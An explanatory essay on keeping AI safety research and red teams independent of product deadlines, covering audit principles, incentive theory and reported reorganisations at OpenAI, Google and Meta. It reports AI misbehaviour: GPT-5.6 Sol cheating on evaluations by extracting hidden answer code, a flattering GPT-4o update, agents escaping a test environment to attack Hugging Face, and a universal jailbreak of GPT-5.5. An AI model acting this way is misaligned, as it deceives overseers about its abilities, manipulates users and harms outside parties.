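# How AI safety research and red teams are kept independent of product delivery

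## What does it mean for a safety team to be independent?

Companies that train large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ people to find out how those models fail or cause harm. The companies also sell access to the models and schedule their releases, so a safety team may have to criticise a product shortly before its employer wants to sell it. A safety team is organisationally independent if its position in the company lets it choose its questions, do its work and report its results without control by the people whose work it examines. Those people mostly work in product delivery, where managers judge work by whether a model or feature comes out on the planned date.

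METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares the published policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve contain some provision for accountability, but the testers hold quite different positions from one company to the next. At Magic, which builds coding models, the engineering team runs the evaluations. NVIDIA describes separate risk teams with authority to intervene in development timelines and launch decisions. These positions vary partly because the word "safety" covers at least four jobs.

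### Four jobs under one name

A safety research team studies future risks from AI systems, whether or not a product needs the answer now. It might study whether a model could learn to behave well only while someone is testing it. This work needs protection from product deadlines more than from any particular colleague. No launch depends on it, so a manager facing a launch will be tempted to borrow the researchers. Working closely with the people who train the models gives the researchers models to study, and it does less harm than it would for a team that judges releases, which these researchers don't usually do.

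A release may depend on the results of red-teaming and capability evaluations. A red team attacks a system to find failures before others do. A capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that the people who build a model often evaluate it too. They have strong incentives to develop and deploy quickly, so they might, "consciously or not", play down a worrying result. Schuett bases this argument on incentives, not on a count of cases, and limits it to the checks that developers run at intervals during training. Before deployment, a separate team might run "assurance evaluations" with prompts that the developers have not seen. This division seems sensible because developers need quick feedback during training, and independence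 matters most for the test that the release depends on.

Building safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or systems that monitor for misuse, is engineering work that belongs close to delivery. The engineers have to know what the product does, and their filter has to be ready when the product launches. The problem arises when they also judge whether the filter works. Internal audit, the unit that checks a company's own controls and reports to the board, has a rule for a similar case. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) allows a head of audit to run another activity temporarily, but requires an independent third party to provide assurance for that activity during the assignment and for the following 12 months. By the same logic, an engineer who builds a filter should not certify it a month later.

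The last job, checking that the company follows its own rules, needs the most independence. In the safety frameworks that Schuett examined, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all committed to pause if their safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely costly, so the people involved have a strong reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate, and they might treat the check as a formality. Schuett wants internal auditors to attend the meetings, interview staff and read the documents. These auditors form the third line in the Three Lines Model, a common scheme for dividing up risk work. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, also separates "assurance" from risk management, but it mentions internal assurance providers only "if available", so a signatory need not have any.

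### Independence and objectivity

An independent team can still be wrong because its members are biased. The IIA defines independence as freedom from conditions that impair the audit function's ability to work in an unbiased manner, while objectivity is a quality of the individual auditor. The IIA's *Glossary Comparison* (2024), which sets the current definitions beside those of 2017, defines objectivity as "an unbiased mental attitude". The 2017 definition added that auditors must not subordinate their judgement on audit matters to others, which made it closer to independence than the current definition is.

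*Independence and Objectivity*, guidance from the Chartered IIA, the professional body for internal auditors in the UK and Ireland, describes what goes wrong when a function has only one of these qualities. Its account applies easily to red teams. Testers who answer only to the board are independent, but they may have made up their minds in advance, in either direction. If they are convinced that a model is dangerous, they can read an ambiguous transcript as proof. If they have examined the same family of models for three years, they can stop noticing its faults, and for that reason the Chartered IIA recommends rotating auditors between areas. A tester who is objective but not independent can see a fault clearly and report it, only for a manager to remove it from the summary.

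Reporting lines and budgets protect a team from interference, while rotation and pre-registration (recording a question and method before anyone knows the results) protect its judgement. So many of the rules concern structure probably because a board can inspect an organisation chart but cannot directly inspect a state of mind. A good position on the chart therefore doesn't prove that a team's findings are right.

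### Eight things a team may or may not control

State auditors have long divided independence into parts. The *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2007), from INTOSAI, the international organisation of national audit offices, sets out eight principles for supreme audit institutions (SAIs). They include secure tenure for the head of the office, unrestricted access to information, freedom to decide what a report contains and when it is published, and adequate resources. *What is SAI independence*, from IDI, a body that supports these offices, distinguishes functional independence (setting one's own audit programme and drafting reports freely) from financial independence (applying directly to parliament for money and spending it freely).

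The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) lists similar situations that may impair the independence of a company's auditors. The head of audit may have no direct contact with the board. Management may try to narrow the agreed scope, restrict access to records or people, press auditors to change their findings, or cut the budget until they cannot do their work.

None of these lists includes the power to stop a release. Including it makes eight things that a team at an AI laboratory may or may not control. At a hypothetical laboratory, a red team of ten people has four weeks before a model launches, so it has at most forty person-weeks.

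- Reporting line: the chain of managers who set the team's goals, pay and promotion. If the team's manager answers to the head of product, the launch date is among that manager's goals as well.
- Choice of questions: the power to decide what to test. The team wants to spend a week on whether the model can break into computer networks unaided, and someone above it may prefer a week on the new voice feature.
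- Reserved budget: compute, money or staff time that others may not draw on. Without one, engineers with a late fault to repair can take the team's machines for the weekend.
- Access to models and data: the ability to use the versions and records that a test requires. The ten testers need the version that customers will get, a version without its trained refusals, and the usage logs.
- Time: the interval between the arrival of a testable model and the day the findings are due. If the model arrives ten days late and the launch stays put, twenty-eight days become eighteen.
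- Publication: the freedom to report results in the team's own words, inside the company and outside it. The team writes that a simple trick defeats the filter in three attempts out of ten, and a reviewer may be able to cut the sentence.
- Pay and dismissal: the power over raises, bonuses and jobs. The team leader who wrote that sentence has an annual review next month, and somebody conducts it.
- Decision rights: formal authority to approve, delay or stop a training run or release. The team may be able to impose a two-week delay, or only to recommend one.

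Access to the model matters more than it may seem. OpenAI's safety framework, in a passage METR reproduces, calls for capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, because a refusal can hide an ability that an attacker later brings out. A team with only the customer version might miss such abilities and report in good faith that it found very little.

The manager someone reports to usually decides their pay and dismissal, but a company can separate these powers from day-to-day reporting. Under the IIA's approach, the board authorises the appointment and removal of the head of audit and has a say in their pay, while the head of audit often reports day to day to a member of management, preferably the chief executive. On budgets, signatories of the EU code must ensure "adequate resources" for the people who hold risk roles, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's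 *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Adequate resources are not necessarily reserved ones, which matters when two departments want the same machines.

People disagree about whether a safety team should have decision rights, such as a veto over releases. A veto prevents others from noting the team's findings and carrying on anyway. But a team that approves a release becomes partly responsible for it, and would be checking its own work if it later reviewed the approval. Internal auditors avoid this problem by advising without taking on management responsibilities, a condition in the Institute of Internal Auditors' definition of advisory services. A laboratory that wants both a veto and a later review probably has to give them to different people.

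### The same ten people in three places

With every other rule unchanged, the hypothetical red team reports first to the head of product, then to the head of research, and finally to an executive who reports to the board and runs neither department.

| | Under the head of product | Under the head of research | Under an executive who reports to the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Ends with the person who must make the launch | Ends with the person who built the model | Ends with someone who did neither |
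| Choice of questions | Launch features come first | Wider, with a pull towards research interests | The team's own plan, agreed with the executive |
| Reserved budget | None; product fixes compete for machines | None; training runs compete for machines | None until someone grants one |
| Access | Easy for the launch version and logs, harder for the version without refusals | Easy for the version without refusals, harder for the logs | By request to both departments |
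| Time | Four weeks | Four weeks | Four weeks |
| Publication | Company review before release outside | The same | The same outside, with a route to the board inside |
| Pay and dismissal | Head of product | Head of research | The executive |
| Decision rights | None | None | None |

Each move changes the reporting line, power over pay, choice of questions and access. Time and decision rights stay the same. The budget is still not reserved, although a different department now competes for it. Publication changes only in the last column, and only inside the company. The team under the board-level executive still has forty person-weeks and can still only advise, but the head of product can no longer stop its advice from reaching the board. That may help a lot if the board is willing to act, but rather little if it hears the advice the evening before the launch.

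Moving a red team into research removes the launch date from its boss's goals but creates another conflict of interest. The IIA gives the example of a head of audit who reports to the chief financial officer and has to audit the treasury, which the same officer runs. A red team that reports to the head of research is in much the same position when it tests that department's model. In July 2026 OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, also described one executive in charge of both. The argument for this arrangement is that the testers see the model earlier, possibly months before the four weeks begin, and can question the person who trained it face to face.

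A safety team loses access as it moves further from product teams, unless the company's rules guarantee that access. The IIA counts it as interference when management fails to provide information promptly, but a department four weeks from a launch can have many innocent reasons for delay. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, published by the campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech, raised this concern in August 2026, when Google was moving a 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs department. The fear was that the team would lose both access and independence by being further from the people who build the models.

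Independence is therefore a matter of degree. INTOSAI acknowledged in its declaration that no national audit office meets all of the detailed provisions. A team can also be independent in some ways and not in others. At Magic, a small company, the engineers who build the models also test them, but company policy requires them to tell the board immediately if a model crosses the set thresholds, a route that many teams more separate from development don't have.

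The same change can also strengthen a team's independence in one respect and weaken it in another. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a possible example at the small Commerce Department centre that tests AI models. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the industry. Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps more money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Both predictions could turn out to be right. The centre was already in a weak position, as one director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and by August members of Congress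 were asking why its public reports had stopped.

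## How does a release date change safety work?

A launch date can weaken a safety team even if no manager overrules it. In the earlier example, the red team lost ten days of testing because the model arrived late. A launch date can also take researchers and computers away from the team, steer it towards questions that matter for the next release, and affect how and when it reports its findings. Most of the evidence comes from press interviews, often with anonymous sources, and from one large study of published papers.

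### Less time to test

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models. GPT-4, released in 2023, was tested for six months. The newspaper's sources were eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* took the word "reckless" from a current tester.

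The sources also described shallower tests. OpenAI had committed to testing whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon, which requires special datasets, extra model training and outside experts. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the newspaper found that OpenAI had run these tests only on older, less capable models.

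OpenAI agreed that its tests had become shorter but gave a different reason. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said in CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits* (May 2025) that testing took less time because the company had become better at it. A spokesperson added that OpenAI had put more computers and staff into the work.

A tight schedule may also force testers to start before the model is finished. OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability tests for o1, a 2024 model, on earlier versions, not the final one. Heidecke replied that those versions were nearly final and that the later changes were too small to make o1 much more capable. That is a reasonable answer about capability, but a small update can still change a model's behavior, as OpenAI discovered with GPT-4o in April 2025.

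After testing ends, safety teams still need time to interpret the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, cites press reports from 2024 and 2025 of releases that left only hours or days for this. It asks developers to state, preferably in days, how long their safety teams had to interpret the results before deployment. If developers did, outsiders would no longer have to rely on anonymous testers for that figure.

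### What a lost week costs

How likely a shorter test is to miss a failure depends on how quickly testers find failures. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has one serious failure and testers find it at a constant rate of 0.25 per week. The probability that they find it within t weeks is 1 − e^(−0.25t). Because the rate is constant, testers who haven't yet found the failure have a 22% chance of finding it in the next week, however long they have already searched.

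| Weeks of testing | Constant rate of 0.25 per week | Three weeks of preparation, then 0.25 per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 0% |
| 2 | 39% | 0% |
| 4 | 63% | 22% |
| 8 | 86% | 71% |

At the constant rate, eight weeks of testing miss the failure about one time in seven, and one week misses it almost four times in five. Cutting a test from eight weeks to seven lowers the chance of finding the failure by only about four percentage points, while cutting it from two weeks to one lowers the chance by seventeen. For the red team whose testing was cut from twenty-eight days to eighteen, the chance would fall from 63% to 47%.

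Real testing is unlikely to proceed at a constant rate. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that outside testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious faults, because they usually lack time to design new methods, build testing software or repeat failed tests. The rate of finding a subtle fault may therefore be close to zero at first, as in the table's last column, which would make a one-week test nearly useless for finding it.

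Testers can also find faults more slowly over time, because they find the easy ones first. Some faults may never show up with the methods available, however long testing lasts. If the developer changes the model partway through, some of the earlier work no longer applies to the version customers will get.

Heidecke is in effect arguing that the rate has gone up. To reach 86% in one week instead of eight, testers would have to work eight times as fast, at a rate of 2 per week. Automation might achieve this for faults that people already know how to test for. It seems less likely to help with a new kind of fault, because someone first has to think of the test.

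### How long testers get

Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. METR said it had less time with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than with earlier models, and that the limits on its evaluation prevented robust conclusions about the two models' capabilities. But testing windows have not shrunk with every model, since METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release later that year.

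Figures for 2026 are hard to find. METR (2026) lists the versions and documents that OpenAI provided for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no number of days. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round GPT-5.5's safeguards across many requests. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own tests confirmed this, but the institute could not properly test the final version of the safeguards.

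Transformer doesn't explain why the institute couldn't do so, and the release date may have had nothing to do with it. The case does show why a team needs time for more than finding a fault. Somebody then has to repair the fault and somebody has to try to break the repair, and both jobs come last, closest to the launch.

Longer tests have drawbacks too. The developer's staff have to supervise outside testers for longer, and the launch may happen later. Charnock and colleagues also point out that a model can change considerably during the 20 days, so the version under test may differ from the one the company releases. A developer could prevent this by freezing the model for four weeks, but a product department wants to avoid that delay.

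### Researchers and computers on loan

Even a team with enough time before a release can run short of people and computers. Long-term safety research is the easiest place to borrow them from, since no launch depends on it. Each request looks sensible to the manager who makes it, but if a laboratory releases a model every few months, the requests can continue all year.

The best-documented case comes from Meta, though it concerns general research rather than safety. FAIR, the company's Fundamental AI Research unit, was founded in 2013 and let small teams work on projects that might fail. Several former employees told CNBC that after layoffs began in late 2022, managers directed FAIR's researchers to work more closely with product teams. In 2024 Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox, took charge of FAIR to connect research more closely with GenAI, the group that builds Meta's Llama models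 and its assistant. People familiar with the matter said that GenAI then took computing resources and staff from FAIR. Meta also eliminated the job of Kim Hazelwood, a director who helped oversee the unit that managed FAIR's computers.

Meta denied that it was abandoning the unit. A spokesperson said that its commitment to FAIR "remains strong", and Joelle Pineau, who was leaving as its head, said that exploratory research still had strong support. CNBC's account doesn't give figures for how much computing power or how many people moved, so the size of FAIR's loss is unclear. Some researchers also left for rivals or to start companies, and Meta's product managers didn't necessarily cause those departures. But the people who spoke to CNBC describe the same shift from work with no launch date to work with one.

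Lending a safety researcher to a launch for two weeks can be worthwhile, because the researcher may repair a fault that would have reached millions of users and may return with a better idea of which problems matter in practice. The value of the loan depends partly on whether the researcher does return. A reserved budget limits such loans only if the department with the launch can't overrule it. The same condition applies to the fifth of its computing power that OpenAI pledged to its Superalignment team in 2023.

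### Why the measurable job wins

None of this requires a manager who thinks safety unimportant. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave a more general explanation in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which considers how to pay an employee who has two tasks. The employer pays a wage

w = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂,

where a is a fixed salary, x₁ and x₂ are the measured outputs of the tasks, and b₁ and b₂ are the rewards for each unit of output. At an AI laboratory, x₁ might be features that ship on time and x₂ the serious faults that an employee discovers.

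Each measured output depends on effort plus luck. Luck matters little for x₁, because anyone can see whether a feature shipped, but it matters a great deal for x₂. One tester may work carefully for a month on a sound model and find nothing, while another finds a fault by chance on the first morning. A large b₂ would make testers' pay depend on this luck. The employee in the theory dislikes risk and would demand a higher salary to compensate, so the employer keeps b₂ small.

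Both tasks also draw on the employee's energy, so an hour on one makes an hour on the other more tiring. The employee puts more effort into each task until the reward for a little more would only just make up for the added fatigue. A higher reward for features therefore leads the employee to put less effort into faults, even if the reward for faults stays the same.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Let e₁ and e₂ be the employee's effort on features and on faults, let b₁ and b₂ be the rewards per unit of each, and let the cost of effort be ½e₁² + ½e₂² + ½e₁e₂. The last term represents the competition between the tasks. The employee's best choice satisfies b₁ = e₁ + ½e₂ and b₂ = e₂ + ½e₁. If both rewards are 1, the employee puts ⅔ of a unit of effort into each task. If the employer raises b₁ to 1.5 but not b₂, effort on features doubles to 1⅓ and effort on faults halves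 to ⅓. Total effort has gone up, so a manager may well think the employee is doing better.

The employer could raise b₂ to match, but would have to pay for the extra risk. It could also lower b₁ and accept slower launches. Holmström and Milgrom show that dividing the work can be better than either. One employee does the tasks that are easy to measure and earns strong rewards for them, while another does the tasks that are hard to measure and earns a nearly flat salary. The second employee has no launch bonus, so the product department's incentives don't draw effort away from safety.

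This conclusion depends on several assumptions. The employer has to value both tasks, and a company that cares only about launching first doesn't. People on a flat salary must be willing to work reasonably hard without a bonus, which seems plausible for researchers who chose the subject because it worries them. The basic version also assumes that pay rises in a straight line with measured output, that luck follows a normal distribution and that employees can't fake the measurements. Real pay at a laboratory includes promotions and company shares, so a safety researcher who owns many shares still gains from a successful launch, regardless of their job description.

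The theory can also favour keeping the tasks together, if working on one makes the other easier. An engineer who trained a model may be able to test it faster than a stranger could, and will probably know where to look. Separating the jobs therefore makes sense only if the competition for the employee's effort outweighs the benefit of knowing both. Holmström and Milgrom's equations can't be used to determine which is larger at a particular laboratory.

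### Which questions get asked

If a safety team's work is judged by how useful it is for the next launch, the team may change which questions it studies even while its staff and budget stay the same. Research that could improve the next model is easier to defend at a planning meeting than research on how users' habits change after three years with a chatbot. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this shift in published work.

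The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The papers came from OpenAlex, a public database of research, and from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers used a keyword search and then a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and used a language model to sort these into eight categories. When a paper had authors at several institutions, they divided the credit in proportion to each institution's number of authors.

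The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment (getting a model to behave as intended) and on testing and evaluation, both of which mostly happen before release. A separate keyword search covered problems that arise in use, such as medical and financial applications, misinformation, persuasion, false statements and copyright. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with these, about 67 out of 1,527 after the adjustment for authorship. Six were about behavioural problems such as persuasion and flattery, and none covered addiction or people's relationships with chatbots.

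Universities don't launch chatbots, but their figure was only 6%, close to the companies' 4%, so release dates can explain at most a little of the neglect. The companies also devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12% at the universities. Strauss and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that many researchers worry more about catastrophic risks from future models than about present products. These researchers would choose to study alignment even at a laboratory that sold no products.

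The method also has limits. Keyword searches of titles and abstracts can miss relevant papers or catch irrelevant ones, and the researchers did not collect papers by hand from Meta's website. More importantly, they could count only published work. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because the company chose to keep more of its research private. A company might have studied addiction at length without publishing the results, so a lack of papers may reflect secrecy rather than neglect.

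The study also complicates the case for keeping safety researchers away from products. Companies hold the records of how people use their models, and outsiders rarely see them, so researchers close to the product team are well placed to study what happens after release. But they may also have the strongest reasons not to publish embarrassing findings.

### Findings that come late or carry too little weight

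A team can finish its work and still have little effect on the release. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers said an update to GPT-4o "felt" slightly off. Users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI released it. Within days, screenshots of the model's excessive flattery had spread online and the company withdrew the update. It later said the launch was "the wrong call" and that it should have paid closer attention to the testers, who had noticed something that had not shown up in its other measurements.

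This fits Holmström and Milgrom's account rather well, because the company could measure users' approval but not a tester's unease. However, CNBC did not report that a deadline forced the decision. OpenAI might have made the same choice with another month, since more time alone would not have changed how much weight it gave to the testers.

Google announced Gemini 2.5 on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's workings, limits and dangers. It published an incomplete card on 16 April and added the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities on 28 April, more than a month after the release. Google had written in a blog post that it ran such tests on its most advanced models "prior to their release", but later removed those words. It told CNBC that it had always been committed to developing AI responsibly. For a month, nobody outside the company could check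 whether it had tested the model at all, though the delay doesn't prove that Google tested late.

Softening a finding is harder to detect, partly because an honest tester may have several numbers to choose from. METR tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measuring length by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR published both figures and said neither was robust. A team with a launch the next morning could truthfully report only the lower figure, which would make the model look much less capable.

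OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post because it drew on confidential information. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. An internal team usually has no chance to tell the public what its reviewers changed. Schedule pressure can also affect what people are willing to report, a problem investigators examined after the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003.

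### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI because agents running on its experimental models had escaped a testing environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

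According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued its experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. The complaint says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September. His office says OpenAI still hasn't answered its detailed questions.

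OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general's office. The company had earlier called the July attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated testing environments.

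These are allegations, and they differ from the press accounts of 2024 and 2025. The complaint's opening pages concern containment and monitoring during OpenAI's training and testing of its models, rather than a shortened test before a launch. They give no example of a release date that led someone to skip a safeguard. If the state proves its account of the company's culture, the effects of haste would extend beyond the last weeks before a release to experiments on models that no customer has seen. Bonta is asking the judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, losing those profits would reduce the reward for speed.

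## What happened when OpenAI and Google moved their safety teams?

Between May 2024 and early 2026, OpenAI closed three teams that worked on the long-term effects of AI, and in July 2026 it put its safety teams under a research executive. At Google, about 90 people who assess the risks of Gemini models were due to move in September 2026 from Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds the models, to Google's public policy department. Both moves led to complaints that the teams would lose independence, even though OpenAI's brought safety work closer to model development and Google's took it further away.

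### The promise of a fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would study how to control a future AI system smarter than all humans combined. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and longtime OpenAI researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips (GPUs) that train and run models.

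Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, drew on half a dozen people who knew the team's work. One of them said that OpenAI never set clear rules for calculating the 20%. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the total in the fourth year. The table compares these readings for an imaginary company whose secured machines supply 100 units of computing a year.

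| What the promise might mean | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it in the fourth year | 1 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 20 |

Under the most generous reading, the team would get four times as much as under either of the others. But its share of OpenAI's computing capacity would still shrink as the company grew, because the promise covered only the capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the imaginary company's capacity doubled every year, 20 units would be 20% of it in the first year and 2.5% in the fourth.

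All of Kahn's sources said the team never received anything close to 20%. If the promise meant 20% every year, OpenAI broke it. If it meant 5% a year, a team with 5% of the machines would have been on schedule. If most of the computing was due in the fourth year, nobody could have called the promise broken before July 2026. The sources had no doubt that the company had failed to deliver. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

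In practice the team drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Between these reviews, researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects. According to Kahn's sources, senior managers routinely rejected Superalignment's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Neither replied to Kahn. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the compute shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

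Five sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, a board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who then got his job back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its computing power. But another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. Either way, the team never had a reserved budget and had to win its computing power again every quarter, so it depended on having an influential leader to argue for it.

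Sutskever left and Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024. OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was closing the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him and set out a different approach, with more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. Two years before the merger of safety and research, they argued for integration, with "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities".

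A possible innocent explanation is that OpenAI simply closed a division it no longer needed, while the division's leaders fought to stay relevant. A 2024 commentary in Lawfare rejected this because Sutskever and Leike were talented engineers whose skills were useful well beyond safety. Leike, for example, had helped invent the training method that made chatbots practical. This is a good reason to think the two men were sincere, but it doesn't show that they were right about the research, since Altman and Brockman may have been equally sincere in believing that people learn more from testing current models.

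### Two smaller teams close

Other safety researchers were leaving in the same period. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system as smart as any person. He said about 16 were left by August. He did not think they had coordinated their departures and described "people sort of individually giving up". His figures are estimates and don't separate those who left in protest from those who got a better offer.

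In October 2024 OpenAI closed AGI Readiness, a team that advised on how well prepared the company and the rest of the world were for artificial general intelligence. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left at the same time.

A month earlier, Altman had announced that Joshua Achiam would lead another team, Mission Alignment, which was meant to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that its seven employees moved to other teams and that Achiam became the company's "chief futurist". He told colleagues in July that he was leaving.

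These closures have less to do with independence than the end of Superalignment does. Neither team seems to have had a say over releases, and one was a group of seven that promoted the company's mission, which made it more like an internal adviser than a red team. But the closures left OpenAI with fewer people whose job was to think about problems that no current product had.

### OpenAI puts safety under research

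The July 2026 merger affected people who worked much closer to releases. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. His work had included the tests for dangerous capabilities, according to Stan. Zeff, who broke the story in Wired, had seen a staff memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Mia Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety, and the safety teams would report to her. Saachi Jain replaced Heidecke on an interim basis, reporting to Glaese.

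Mark Chen gave two reasons. He wrote in the memo that OpenAI was training models at "a much faster cadence" and releasing them at shorter intervals, and that this made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. He told Wired that safety work should be "integrated with frontier-model development" and have an earlier, more direct part in decisions about models, products and launches.

Both reasons are plausible. If a laboratory trains new models in quick succession, a safety team that waits for a finished one will always be late, and some faults are probably much easier to fix during training than afterwards. A team inside research can suggest a change to the training data in March to fix a fault that an outside team might not find until May. People who help to train models also know which tests have become too easy, so their work is less likely to be out of date.

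*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a commentary on the merger, objects that the same managers now want the model to succeed and judge whether it is safe enough. Safety staff report to Glaese, who reports to Mark Chen, whose department makes the models. Shorter release cycles, which were Chen's reason for integrating the teams, can also be a reason to separate them. They make the conflict worse because a manager with more launches in a year has more occasions on which a worrying result is inconvenient.

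However, Glaese did not take over the product teams, which Brockman leads. It isn't clear that she is responsible for the launch date, and she may be better placed to resist it than a safety head with no other authority. But a research executive also wants models released, because releases show the rest of the world what the department has done. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader.

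### Does the Preparedness team still exist?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to prevent it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, the company described the change as part of a simplification before going public. Altman had asked employees to cut back on "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT.

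OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin (2026) for *OpenAI preparedness team*. The company gave ETV Bharat the same statement for *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Constantin's outlet had not asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. It added the denial at the top of the article and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

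The two accounts agree on much of what happened. Senior staff now handle the different kinds of risk, and the work continues. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports that Dylan Scandinaro, who came from Anthropic in February and led Preparedness, is staying at OpenAI to focus on self-improving AI. Engadget referred to "staff cuts", but Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

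They disagree about whether these people still form a team. The disagreement is partly about the word "team", but it could matter in practice. Constantin objected that no single team now has a complete view of the risks. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, a cybersecurity specialist might study how the agents got in while a specialist in self-improving AI studies how agents come to work around their limits, and someone would still have to notice that both are studying the same problem.

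OpenAI replied, in effect, that Jain can do this. She may well be able to, though she also has to run the rest of the safety work. If the three leaders share a budget and one person writes a combined assessment before each release, OpenAI has kept most of what makes a team useful. If each leader has to ask a different department for machines, the Financial Times's description seems closer to the truth.

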